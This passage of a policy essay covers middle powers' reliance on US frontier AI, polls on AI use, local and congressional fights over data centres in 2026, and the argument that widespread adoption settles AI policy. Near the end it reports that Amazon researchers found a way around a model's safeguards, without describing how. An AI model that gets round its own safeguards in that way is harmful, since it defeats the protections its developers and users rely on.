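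Leicht's claim about the benefits is weaker. He accepts that Europeans might get better products and cheaper goods, and so be better off in absolute terms, but he worries that they would lose power relative to the United States. He also concedes that if a new product takes 24 months to reach the market, a few months' lead in research hardly matters. The lead becomes important only if AI also speeds up factories and testing.

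Whether free-riding works therefore depends on conditions the free rider doesn't control. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) identifies two: how fast frontier models improve, and how much better they are than cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a country can buy or download what it needs. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both a reason and the ability to ration access. So far, prices and performance favour the free rider, but the June order showed that rationing can begin before the gap is very large.

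A country that does not build frontier models benefits when foreign laboratories are careful, but it cannot make them careful by buying subscriptions to their models. A government that fears humans will lose control of AI has more to gain from limits on training abroad than from a ban at home, and it needs something to bargain with to get those limits.

### A joint frontier model

Leicht has worked out what it would take for middle powers to stop depending on others. His coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. He gives rough costs for four years:

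| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters on side, for example with cheaper electricity | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |

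The project would need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, which the US government could refuse to export. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to respond by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines and other supplies. The project would also need American coding agents at the start, because they do much of the work in a modern AI laboratory.

He doesn't expect any treasury to readily spend so much on a speculative project with no clear business case. He is even more critical of building a cheaper model that stays a few months behind. If the United States restricts access to its frontier models, a country trying to follow can't see what it is supposed to copy, and if access stays open, buying the better model is cheaper than building a worse one.

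Garicano and Saa-Requejo want such a follower, with published weights, to keep prices down and provide a fallback. Leicht's objection does not account for cut-offs that last weeks or affect only some users, when a slightly older model would be very useful. But existing open-weight models do that job, so paying for another makes sense mainly as insurance in case American and Chinese companies stop publishing their weights.

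The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that middle powers pool their existing bargaining strength to negotiate for access. The United States could still break up the coalition by offering one member a better deal, but the members wouldn't have spent $500 billion by then.

### Britain's strategy

Britain has tried to use, host and test frontier AI without paying to compete in building it. It raised its public AI computing capacity from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of calculations per second) within a year of its January 2025 action plan. In April 2026 it launched a £500 million investment programme for British AI firms. It later announced a £1.1 billion hardware plan that includes a national supercomputer for 2030. A group of British firms is also building an open-weight national model.

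This spending gives countries useful independence in running models but little in training them. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The whole hardware plan costs only a few per cent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing for 2026.

Britain's most unusual asset is its AI Security Institute. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says the institute's expertise gives it "international standing that capital cannot buy". But even this asset depends partly on the United States, which has asked laboratories to hold back new models from the institute, according to *Locked in*, a November report by the British think tank IPPR. Without those models, the institute can keep its staff and methods, but it would learn about new dangers later.

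The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) criticises Britain for spending on computers and research without using public purchasing to give British firms their first big customers. The government has also chosen AI as a growth industry while signalling that it will treat the dominant technology companies more leniently. IPPR doubts that Britain could control an essential part of the AI supply chain on its own and recommends that Britain pool its strengths with other middle powers.

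Woodward and Rogoyski count Britain as a country without a frontier laboratory because Google's American parent company owns DeepMind. But many of DeepMind's researchers work in London under British law, so Britain could set conditions on their work, which Kenya and Portugal can't do. Google could respond to strict conditions by moving the work to California, and Britain would then lose influence and tax revenue. If Britain set no conditions, however, it would not be using the little control it gets from hosting frontier research.

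### Harari's AI immigrants

Speaking to leaders at Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI systems to millions of immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but would also take jobs, change the culture and be loyal to a company or government overseas, most probably in America or China. Digital Watch printed the talk in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

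If AI systems are compared to immigrants, a country that builds none still has a policy on admitting them, even if nobody in government chose it. Harari also points out that the United States is inconsistent in encouraging other countries to close their borders to people but open them to American AI.

A border official can stop a person, but a model can serve a clinic in Lisbon from a computer in Virginia, so the government has to control the service through medical licences, purchasing or a block on the website. Officials can learn about every identical copy of a model by testing one, whereas they learn nothing about the next immigrant by interviewing one. But the company can replace every copy overnight with a version that nobody has tested.

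The comparison between AI and immigrants is weakest on loyalty. Immigrants often settle, become citizens and grow attached to their new country, and no foreign government can recall them all. A country that depends on foreign AI has to worry about suddenly losing access to it, as well as about the effects of its arrival. Running an open-weight model at home removes that danger, though the model may still have faults from its original training.

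Harari also tells the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight for him and lost the country to them. The story illustrates the danger of an AI that obeys nobody, which is different from the danger of one that obeys Washington. A country can reduce foreign control by running its own models, but an AI that nobody controls is just as dangerous on a domestic computer.

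Harari's main question for leaders was whether to recognise AIs as *legal persons*, entities that can own property, sue and be sued. Companies already have this status, as do some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but people make decisions for them, whereas an AI could make its own. If the United States let AIs run companies without any human managers, other countries would have to decide whether to let those companies trade.

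Human immigrants are people whatever the law says, so denying them legal status can wrong them. Harari says AIs are not people and that there is no evidence they feel anything. On his account, a government wrongs no AI by denying it legal status. Refusal would prevent few of the changes he describes, because an employer can replace an accountant with software that has no right to own a bank account. It would mainly keep a person answerable for what a company does. British law already requires every company formed in Britain to have a human director, but that rule doesn't cover a foreign company that trades there.

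## How many people use AI, and what they want done about it

More than a billion people now use AI. It usually enters a country through individuals opening apps and employers buying subscriptions, without a government decision to allow it. In polls across many countries, people who use AI often say they worry about it too, and most people want governments to regulate it.

### Who counts as a user

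OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A few months earlier, Google had reported 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Many of those people had typed an ordinary search without asking for AI. Any worldwide total depends heavily on whether it includes people who come across AI inside another product.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that about one in six people worldwide used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. Among people of working age, the share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore, but only 28% in the United States, whose companies make most of the leading products. Microsoft bases these estimates on data its software collects, adjusted for devices it can't observe, rather than on a survey.

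Other organisations ask people or firms directly. In early 2025, the American pollster Pew Research Center asked adults whether they had ever used ChatGPT. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks about AI use in the previous three months, and its figures for 2025 range from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. Gallup asked American employees how often they use AI at work in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their AI use in the previous two weeks, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports the bureau's latest result. The consultancy McKinsey asks managers about AI use at their companies.

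| Group | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, early 2025 | Ever used ChatGPT | 34% |
| EU residents aged 16 to 74, 2025 | Any generative AI tool in the past three months | 33% |
| American employees, third quarter of 2026 | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| American employees, third quarter of 2026 | AI at work every day | 16% |
| American businesses, late 2026 | AI in the past two weeks | About 25% |
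| Companies in McKinsey's survey, 2025 | Regular use in at least one part of the business | 88% |

In Gallup's poll, most American employees use AI at work, but only one in six use it on a normal day. The gap between the two business figures is even larger, mostly because the surveys cover different kinds of businesses. The Census Bureau counts a florist with two staff and a bank with 50,000 equally, and most businesses are small. McKinsey surveys many large companies, where one marketing team using AI is enough for a yes. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit.

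Having ever used AI is the weakest of these measures, because it counts a person who tried a chatbot once and disliked it. Daily use is a better measure of how much people would miss AI if it disappeared, though it doesn't show whether they chose to use it. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, suggests that many Chinese workers use AI because they fear falling behind their colleagues.

### Hope and worry

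For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The survey covered more than 28,000 adults outside the United States and about 5,000 Americans. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, where 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea.

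The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People in poorer countries may expect more from AI as a cheap tutor or medical adviser because they have fewer good alternatives. But the survey was online, and online samples contain too many educated city dwellers in countries where many people lack internet access. Income also can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is rich and fairly relaxed about AI.

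China often ranks near the top in such comparisons. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, a yearly survey by a public relations firm, 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Gradient Flow doubts that this reflects much enthusiasm. It describes a common belief in China that nobody can stop a technology once the state makes it a national priority, so people adapt. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a government priority to a stranger.

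*The Coming AI Backlash*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a poll in which 46% of American voters had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones.

People who use AI are often uneasy about it. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of respondents said they used AI regularly and 70% said it needed regulation. Those figures add up to 136%, so at least 36% of respondents must have said both. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT came out, people had become more worried about AI and less trusting of it as use grew.

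In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,500 Americans aged 13 to 28, almost half used AI at least once a week, but 41% said it made them anxious and 36% said it made them excited. A later Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to seek company from a chatbot.

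### Rules, delay and a ban on superintelligence

Nearly everyone tells pollsters that AI should be safe, so a useful question has to offer a trade-off. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition, surveyed about 3,000 adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). Respondents chose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, and 9% chose faster development.

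This is strong evidence that Americans would accept some delay, but Gallup didn't ask how much. It also didn't mention China, the main reason American politicians give for hurrying. A respondent who would accept only a six-month delay for better testing would give the same answer as one who would accept a ten-year halt.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults on the subject in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until someone had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute has an interest in this result, and the 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept development once it was proved safe, whether they expect that proof next year or think it impossible. Still, the poll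 would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for most American adults to support unrestricted development.

Votes against data centres are a better test of how strongly people feel than survey answers are, because a town can lose millions of dollars in tax revenue by rejecting a data centre, while survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a rule. However, these votes are more about buildings than about AI models.

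### Why people object to data centres

Residents usually worry most about their electricity bills. A large data centre may need new power lines, substations and generators, and unless regulators make its owner pay, the utility can spread the cost over all its customers. In North Carolina, the utility Duke Energy expects data centres and other large users to cause more than 80% of its growth in demand (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*).

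Farmers worry most about water. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) reports that an environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells that would supply the complex with millions of gallons. The project's opponents include conservative ranchers as well as environmentalists. Gradient Flow points out that many newer sites recycle their cooling water and may use less than a nearby golf course. But cooling systems vary, so a town still needs figures for the particular site.

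The size and noise of data centres are harder to dispute. One complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is almost two miles long. Neighbours hear constant humming and occasional rattling.

Companies' secrecy made the opposition worse. They often asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so councillors sometimes couldn't tell residents who was building the site or how much power it would use. Contractors leaked the details anyway. Gradient Flow suggests the agreements may have been a business habit rather than a conspiracy, but by the time residents learned the facts, many believed the council had worked against them.

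Data centres can bring large local benefits. Microsoft expected to pay about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026 to Mount Pleasant, a Wisconsin village of about 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident. Building a data centre can employ around 500 people for two to six years. But Wisconsin residents remember that the manufacturer Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs in return for public support and created closer to 1,000.

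American opinion on data centres has moved quickly. Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans would welcome one nearby. In August 2026, University of Massachusetts researchers surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 65% opposed one in their community, including 52% of Republicans (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, Talking Points Memo, 2026). Asked for reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. The two polls used different questions, so they don't measure the exact size of the change.

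People who oppose a data centre in "your community" may dislike AI, or they may dislike having any huge industrial building next door. Support for limiting data centres everywhere is a better guide to views on AI. About six in ten Americans support limiting the number of new ones, according to the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026). Concern about AI's effect on the environment is also rising. In an AP-NORC poll, 53% were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

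### Local bans and moratoriums

Before the midterms, voters began punishing local politicians who backed data centres. In Independence, Missouri, the city council voted 5–4 to approve a data centre for the computing company Nebius, with generous tax rebates. Two of the five supporters lost their primaries. In a September recall election, 68% of voters chose to remove a third, John Perkins, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers*.

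On November 3, communities in ten states voted on ballot measures about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Hubbard, Piqua and two other towns banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more data centres.

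MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Other counts differ slightly, partly because some results came in late and partly because people disagree about which measures to include. One of the 41, for example, was a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. The advocacy outlet More Perfect Union counted 47 measures, of which 44 passed. Its *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% of the 265,967 people who voted on those measures supported some restriction.

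The results are a landslide, but they come from a small and unusual sample. More than 100 million Americans normally vote in a midterm, and a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. The results show that a community facing a data centre will usually vote to restrict it, but not how people in Chicago or Miami would vote on AI.

Other countries restricted new data centres earlier. Singapore paused them from 2019 to 2022, and Amsterdam did so for a year from 2019. The Dutch government halted permits for the largest sites for nine months in 2022, and Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. All of these limits began before ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone was worried about frontier AI, and were responses to shortages of electricity or land. Singapore and the Netherlands later let construction resume under stricter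 conditions, so a moratorium can end once it has served its purpose.

In the United States, local bans may mainly move construction elsewhere. Gradient Flow warns that companies could choose places with weaker environmental rules or less public oversight. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new AI data centres nationwide until strong regulations were in place. An Ohio town that bans data centres generally wants none nearby, but Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are using construction to influence AI policy, and Congress could end their moratorium by passing the rules they want.

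A data centre moratorium has some support in both parties. Edwards (2026) reports in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, has backed one. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, raised concerns about data centres and electricity rates in 2025 and later called for a moratorium. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar bill in the new Congress but doesn't know how far it will get.

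Most other proposals concern who pays. The GRID Savings Act would make data centres that need at least 150 megawatts cover the grid costs they cause. The bipartisan GRID Act goes further and would require owners of new sites above 20 megawatts to supply their own power instead of using the public grid.

The Senate voted on the question twice in the autumn, but neither vote showed how many senators support data centres. On September 30, a Republican bill called the Ratepayer Protection Act failed with 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. The House had passed it 417 to 3. The bill would have required utility regulators only to consider charging large users for the grid upgrades they need. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called it a fraud because he wanted the charge to be mandatory. Democrats also knew that passing it would help its sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, whose opponent was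 calling him "the face of data centers".

On November 9, the Senate voted 73–25 to begin debating the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. One part would make AI companies and data-centre developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need. Almost all of the 25 opponents were Democrats, but several said they supported that part and objected instead to provisions that would speed up approval of energy projects. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin said the bill would weaken water protections and take away communities' say over what companies build there. Jeff Merkley of Oregon feared it would make gas-powered data centres easier to build.

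### Whether data centres decided the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists their other advantages as high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party, though he notes that few people predicted such a large victory.

Exit polls give the best direct evidence that data centres mattered in the 2026 elections. More than half of voters called them a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The campaign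 group Climate Power released that poll, so it had reason to publicise a favourable result.

Before the election, however, only 3% of voters in an NBC News poll named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. The two findings are compatible, because a voter can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. The economy and living costs likewise ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

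If one in five of that 3% switched from the Republicans to the Democrats because of data centres, that would be 0.6% of all voters. The margin would change by 1.2 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the true effect could be larger, because many voters blame data centres for their electricity bills and would tell a pollster that their main concern was prices. But if these voters would have been angry about prices anyway, data centres may have given them something else to blame without changing their vote.

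Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect by rating members of Congress on their support for AI. Of 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 were rated as AI boosters, but only two of five defeated Republican senators were. The House figure doesn't show that members lost because they supported AI, since Republicans were losing seats across the country and were on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were. To show that, Newsweek would need to compare the defeated members with Republicans in similar districts who were more sceptical of AI.

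However, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Campaigns may have used these ads most in difficult races, in which case Democrats who ran them would tend to do worse even if the ads helped. Reason's explanation is that so many Republicans had also turned against data centres that Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them.

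Wisconsin's race for governor fits this second explanation. A column in Wisconsin Watch (2026) points out that Francesca Hong made a moratorium a signature policy in the Democratic primary and did worse than expected. The winner, David Crowley, wanted to build data centres that benefited their communities. In the general election, his Republican opponent pressed him to be tougher, and Crowley came out for a moratorium. The next governor has therefore promised the policy, even though the primary result suggested that voters had rejected it.

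Party loyalty also limited the effect. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (Heatmap News, 2026) concludes that data centres probably changed few votes, although they gave Democrats a useful line of attack. Ads in many races linked Republicans to tax breaks for data centres or donations from their developers, so the ads were partly about corruption and the cost of living. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI campaign groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

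The data-centre issue therefore probably didn't determine who controls Congress, though it may have changed the result in a few close contests. The election had a clearer effect on governors' promises. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that 32 of 34 winning governors supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that states backing a pause contain 41% of the country's planned data-centre capacity.

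Texas matters most because developers want to build so many data centres there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium on new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Heatmap News cites an estimate that a pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned projects, more than 40 times OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Many of these data centres might never have opened even under a governor who wanted them, because developers often announce sites before they have customers, money or a grid connection.

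## Whether widespread use has already settled the question

Almost everyone who uses AI started without waiting for a government to decide whether it should exist. If so many people would resist losing it, it may seem too late to debate whether to allow frontier development. Tyler Cowen made an early version of this argument in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out.

### Cowen's plunge and two replies

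Cowen (2023) wrote that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and no new technology radically changed society. He expected AI to burst the bubble and thought American dominance might end soon as well. He concluded that "ongoing stasis" was not an option, and that since Americans faced an unpredictable future anyway, they might as well have the benefits of AI.

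Cowen wrote that "we already have taken the plunge" with AI. He compared it to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw either effect. Cowen concluded that arguments about AI causing human extinction deserve little weight, because nobody can predict the long-term effects of such a change. He also saw no prospect of an international agreement and didn't want to wait for a Chinese version of the problem.

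When The Free Press republished Cowen's essay, its editor summarized it as saying that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". Cowen's own claim was weaker. He argued that if Americans did nothing, they would probably get the upheaval without the rewards. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) also warned that politicians might extend a pause indefinitely, which they could do only if stopping were possible, so his objection is that stopping would be a mistake.

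The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody could say what it would do, but people would be right to worry. Nor does history provide a reliable probability. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since it took up farming, which suggests a risk near zero, but Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species appeared and wiped out its predecessor, which suggests one near 100%. His own estimate was 33%.

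Cowen's agnosticism also undermines his own optimism. He expected the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-term prediction he says nobody can make.

Alexander joked in response to the line about the plunge that American society was designed to strangle innovation and had finally met a problem that only obstructionists could solve. The votes against data centres in November 2026 give the joke some support, although those voters were blocking construction rather than AI development itself.

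Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, agreed that society was going ahead with AI but thought that much was still undecided. He recalled Germany's health minister saying in early March 2020 that covid was nothing to worry about, and two days later that it was inevitable. Aschenbrenner saw both claims as excuses for doing nothing, when governments could still speed up vaccines and encourage masks. He thought it was too late to stop AI progress, partly because of China, but wanted a very large research programme on controlling AI and independent tests before release.

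Neither reply needed to address the number of users, because Cowen's argument didn't depend on it. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and about 800 million two years later, so if widespread use has settled the question, it did so after Cowen wrote.

### The argument from adoption

A fuller argument from adoption has three premises:

1. People who use AI approve of having it.
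2. So many people and firms depend on AI that no government could now take it away.
3. A country that accepts the use of AI has also accepted its development.

Withdrawing the existing models would be undemocratic if people approve of them and impractical if people depend on them. But neither approval nor dependence gives a government a reason to allow the training of new models unless the third premise is also true.

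### What a purchase reveals

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. If someone who could afford either tea or coffee buys tea, that is evidence they prefer it. This inference, called *revealed preference*, has an advantage over polling, because people have to live with what they buy but not with what they tell a pollster. By this standard, AI is very popular.

But a choice only shows which of the available options someone preferred. An office worker whose colleagues use chatbots can decide whether to use one too. Since she can't choose an office where nobody has one, her subscription is no evidence about which office she would prefer. The same is true of a student who uses AI because the rest of the class does.

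*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that offered people both kinds of choice. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student would receive it only if it was at least as high as the sum the student had named. Students therefore had good reason not to exaggerate, because one who would accept $40 but asked for $60 would miss an offer of $50.

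The students first answered for themselves alone, with everyone else still using the app. They then answered assuming that the other participants at their university were also being asked to stop. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to receive, for all participants at the university, including themselves, to switch the app off.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
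| Payment a user needs to stop alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when others are also asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to stop | $24 | $6 |
| What students would pay for everyone to stop, including those who don't use the app | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user would demand $55 to leave the app alone while others stayed, but would pay $24 to have everyone on campus leave it. By these figures, being the only person without TikTok is $79 worse than living on a campus where nobody has it. These users stay on the app, which makes it harder for others to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. Among users who wanted the app switched off for everyone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

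The students' answers are mixed on whether most users want the apps gone. In the part with money at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to stop. When the researchers asked who would prefer a world without the app, the shares were 33% for TikTok and 57% for Instagram. Each app had a majority of its users against it on only one of the two measures. A campus that gives up TikTok for four weeks is also different from a world without it, and students are not typical of all users. The experiment does show that people can use an app heavily even when many of them regret it.

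### Whether AI is a trap

Much of the appeal of social media comes from other people being there, whereas a chatbot can translate a letter just as well if nobody else uses it. Bursztyn and colleagues included a maps app for comparison, and only 5% of students would have preferred a world without it. Some uses of AI are probably like the maps app, such as photographing a menu abroad to read it in English, which makes nobody else worse off.

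AI is more like TikTok when people use it to get ahead of each other. Suppose 100 equally good candidates apply for one job. If one of them uses AI to write a better application, her chances rise and the other candidates' chances fall. If all of them use it, each has the same 1% chance as before but has also paid for a subscription.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, tested whether parents feel this pressure. They asked American parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, to help with their child's education if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average parent would pay $1.83 more for every extra 10 percentage points, which adds up to about $11, or more than 60%, between 20% and 80%.

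The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but they would still pay almost as much for it. The information did make them more likely to want a rule for everyone. Of these parents, 57% would have preferred a world in which no student could use AI, compared with 44% of those who had heard only about the benefits.

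Fear of a child falling behind is a more likely explanation than parents taking other parents' use as a sign that the product was good. Follow-up experiments found little evidence that they did. The 57% is probably higher than it would be among parents who hadn't just read an alarming result. Even the 44% is remarkable, however, since about nine in ten of the parents said they and their teenagers had already come across AI tools.

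The first premise is therefore weak where AI mainly helps people compete, as in schools and job applications, and stronger where it does something useful in itself. Parents who feel trapped have a reason to want limits on AI in schools, which would free them from the pressure without stopping any training runs. But approval of today's models gives a government little information about the next ones, because nobody has used those yet. Someone can be delighted with a chatbot and still think its makers should not build something far more capable.

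### Lock-in and the Collingridge dilemma

The second premise depends on *lock-in*, a state in which past adoption makes it costly to switch away from a technology. A firm that has used AI for translation for five years may have let its translators go and redesigned its work around instant results. To go back, it would have to hire and train people, and it would lose customers to any competitors that didn't do the same.

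Suppose a product does $10 billion more harm than good each year. If replacing it soon after launch costs $20 billion, a country that withdraws it recovers the cost in two years. Once firms everywhere have adapted to it and replacement costs $100 billion, recovery takes ten years. Withdrawal is still worthwhile if the harm would otherwise have lasted longer than that, but few of the politicians who approve it will still be in office when the cost is recovered.

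This rising cost is one half of the Collingridge dilemma that Amodei cited. The other half is that people don't know what harm a technology will do when it is new. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). For example, early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. It could not have planned for suburbs that people can reach only by car.

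Collingridge thought some control was possible, and he advised governments to prefer technologies that they can easily correct and to keep alternatives in use. His dilemma is therefore a reason to decide early about AI, though people who argue from adoption cite the same difficulty as a reason to stop deciding.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, which tested how much Italian users depended on AI. The authority saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

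*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on programmers. It used public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, to compare changes in output in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among developers who belonged to a company or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks also rose in Italy.

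A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found quite different effects. It followed more than 36,000 developers and added Spain to the comparison. The ban had no systematic effect on the total output of experienced developers, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to do any productive work on GitHub in the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work improved. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners took longer to notice.

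*Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity fell 8.7% immediately after the ban. The studies' results therefore conflict even on whether the ban did harm. Only about 2.4% of developers in the first study released software on a given day, so a halving of releases is a smaller change in absolute terms than it sounds.

None of these results suggests that Italy was locked in. But the 2024 study covers only four working days after the ban, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also built on OpenAI's technology. Anyone determined to use ChatGPT could do so through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. A ban on all such tools in 2026, when AI agents do whole programming tasks, would be far more disruptive. The Italian case better supports the narrower claim that a government can suspend one popular product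 until its maker changes it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The American government did something similar in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

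The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. Mythos 5, the more powerful model, became available again only to government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

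Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the models had been out for only three days. Willison (2026) dates their release to June 9. Few firms could have reorganised their work around them in that time. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026), so most customers could return to what they had used the week before.

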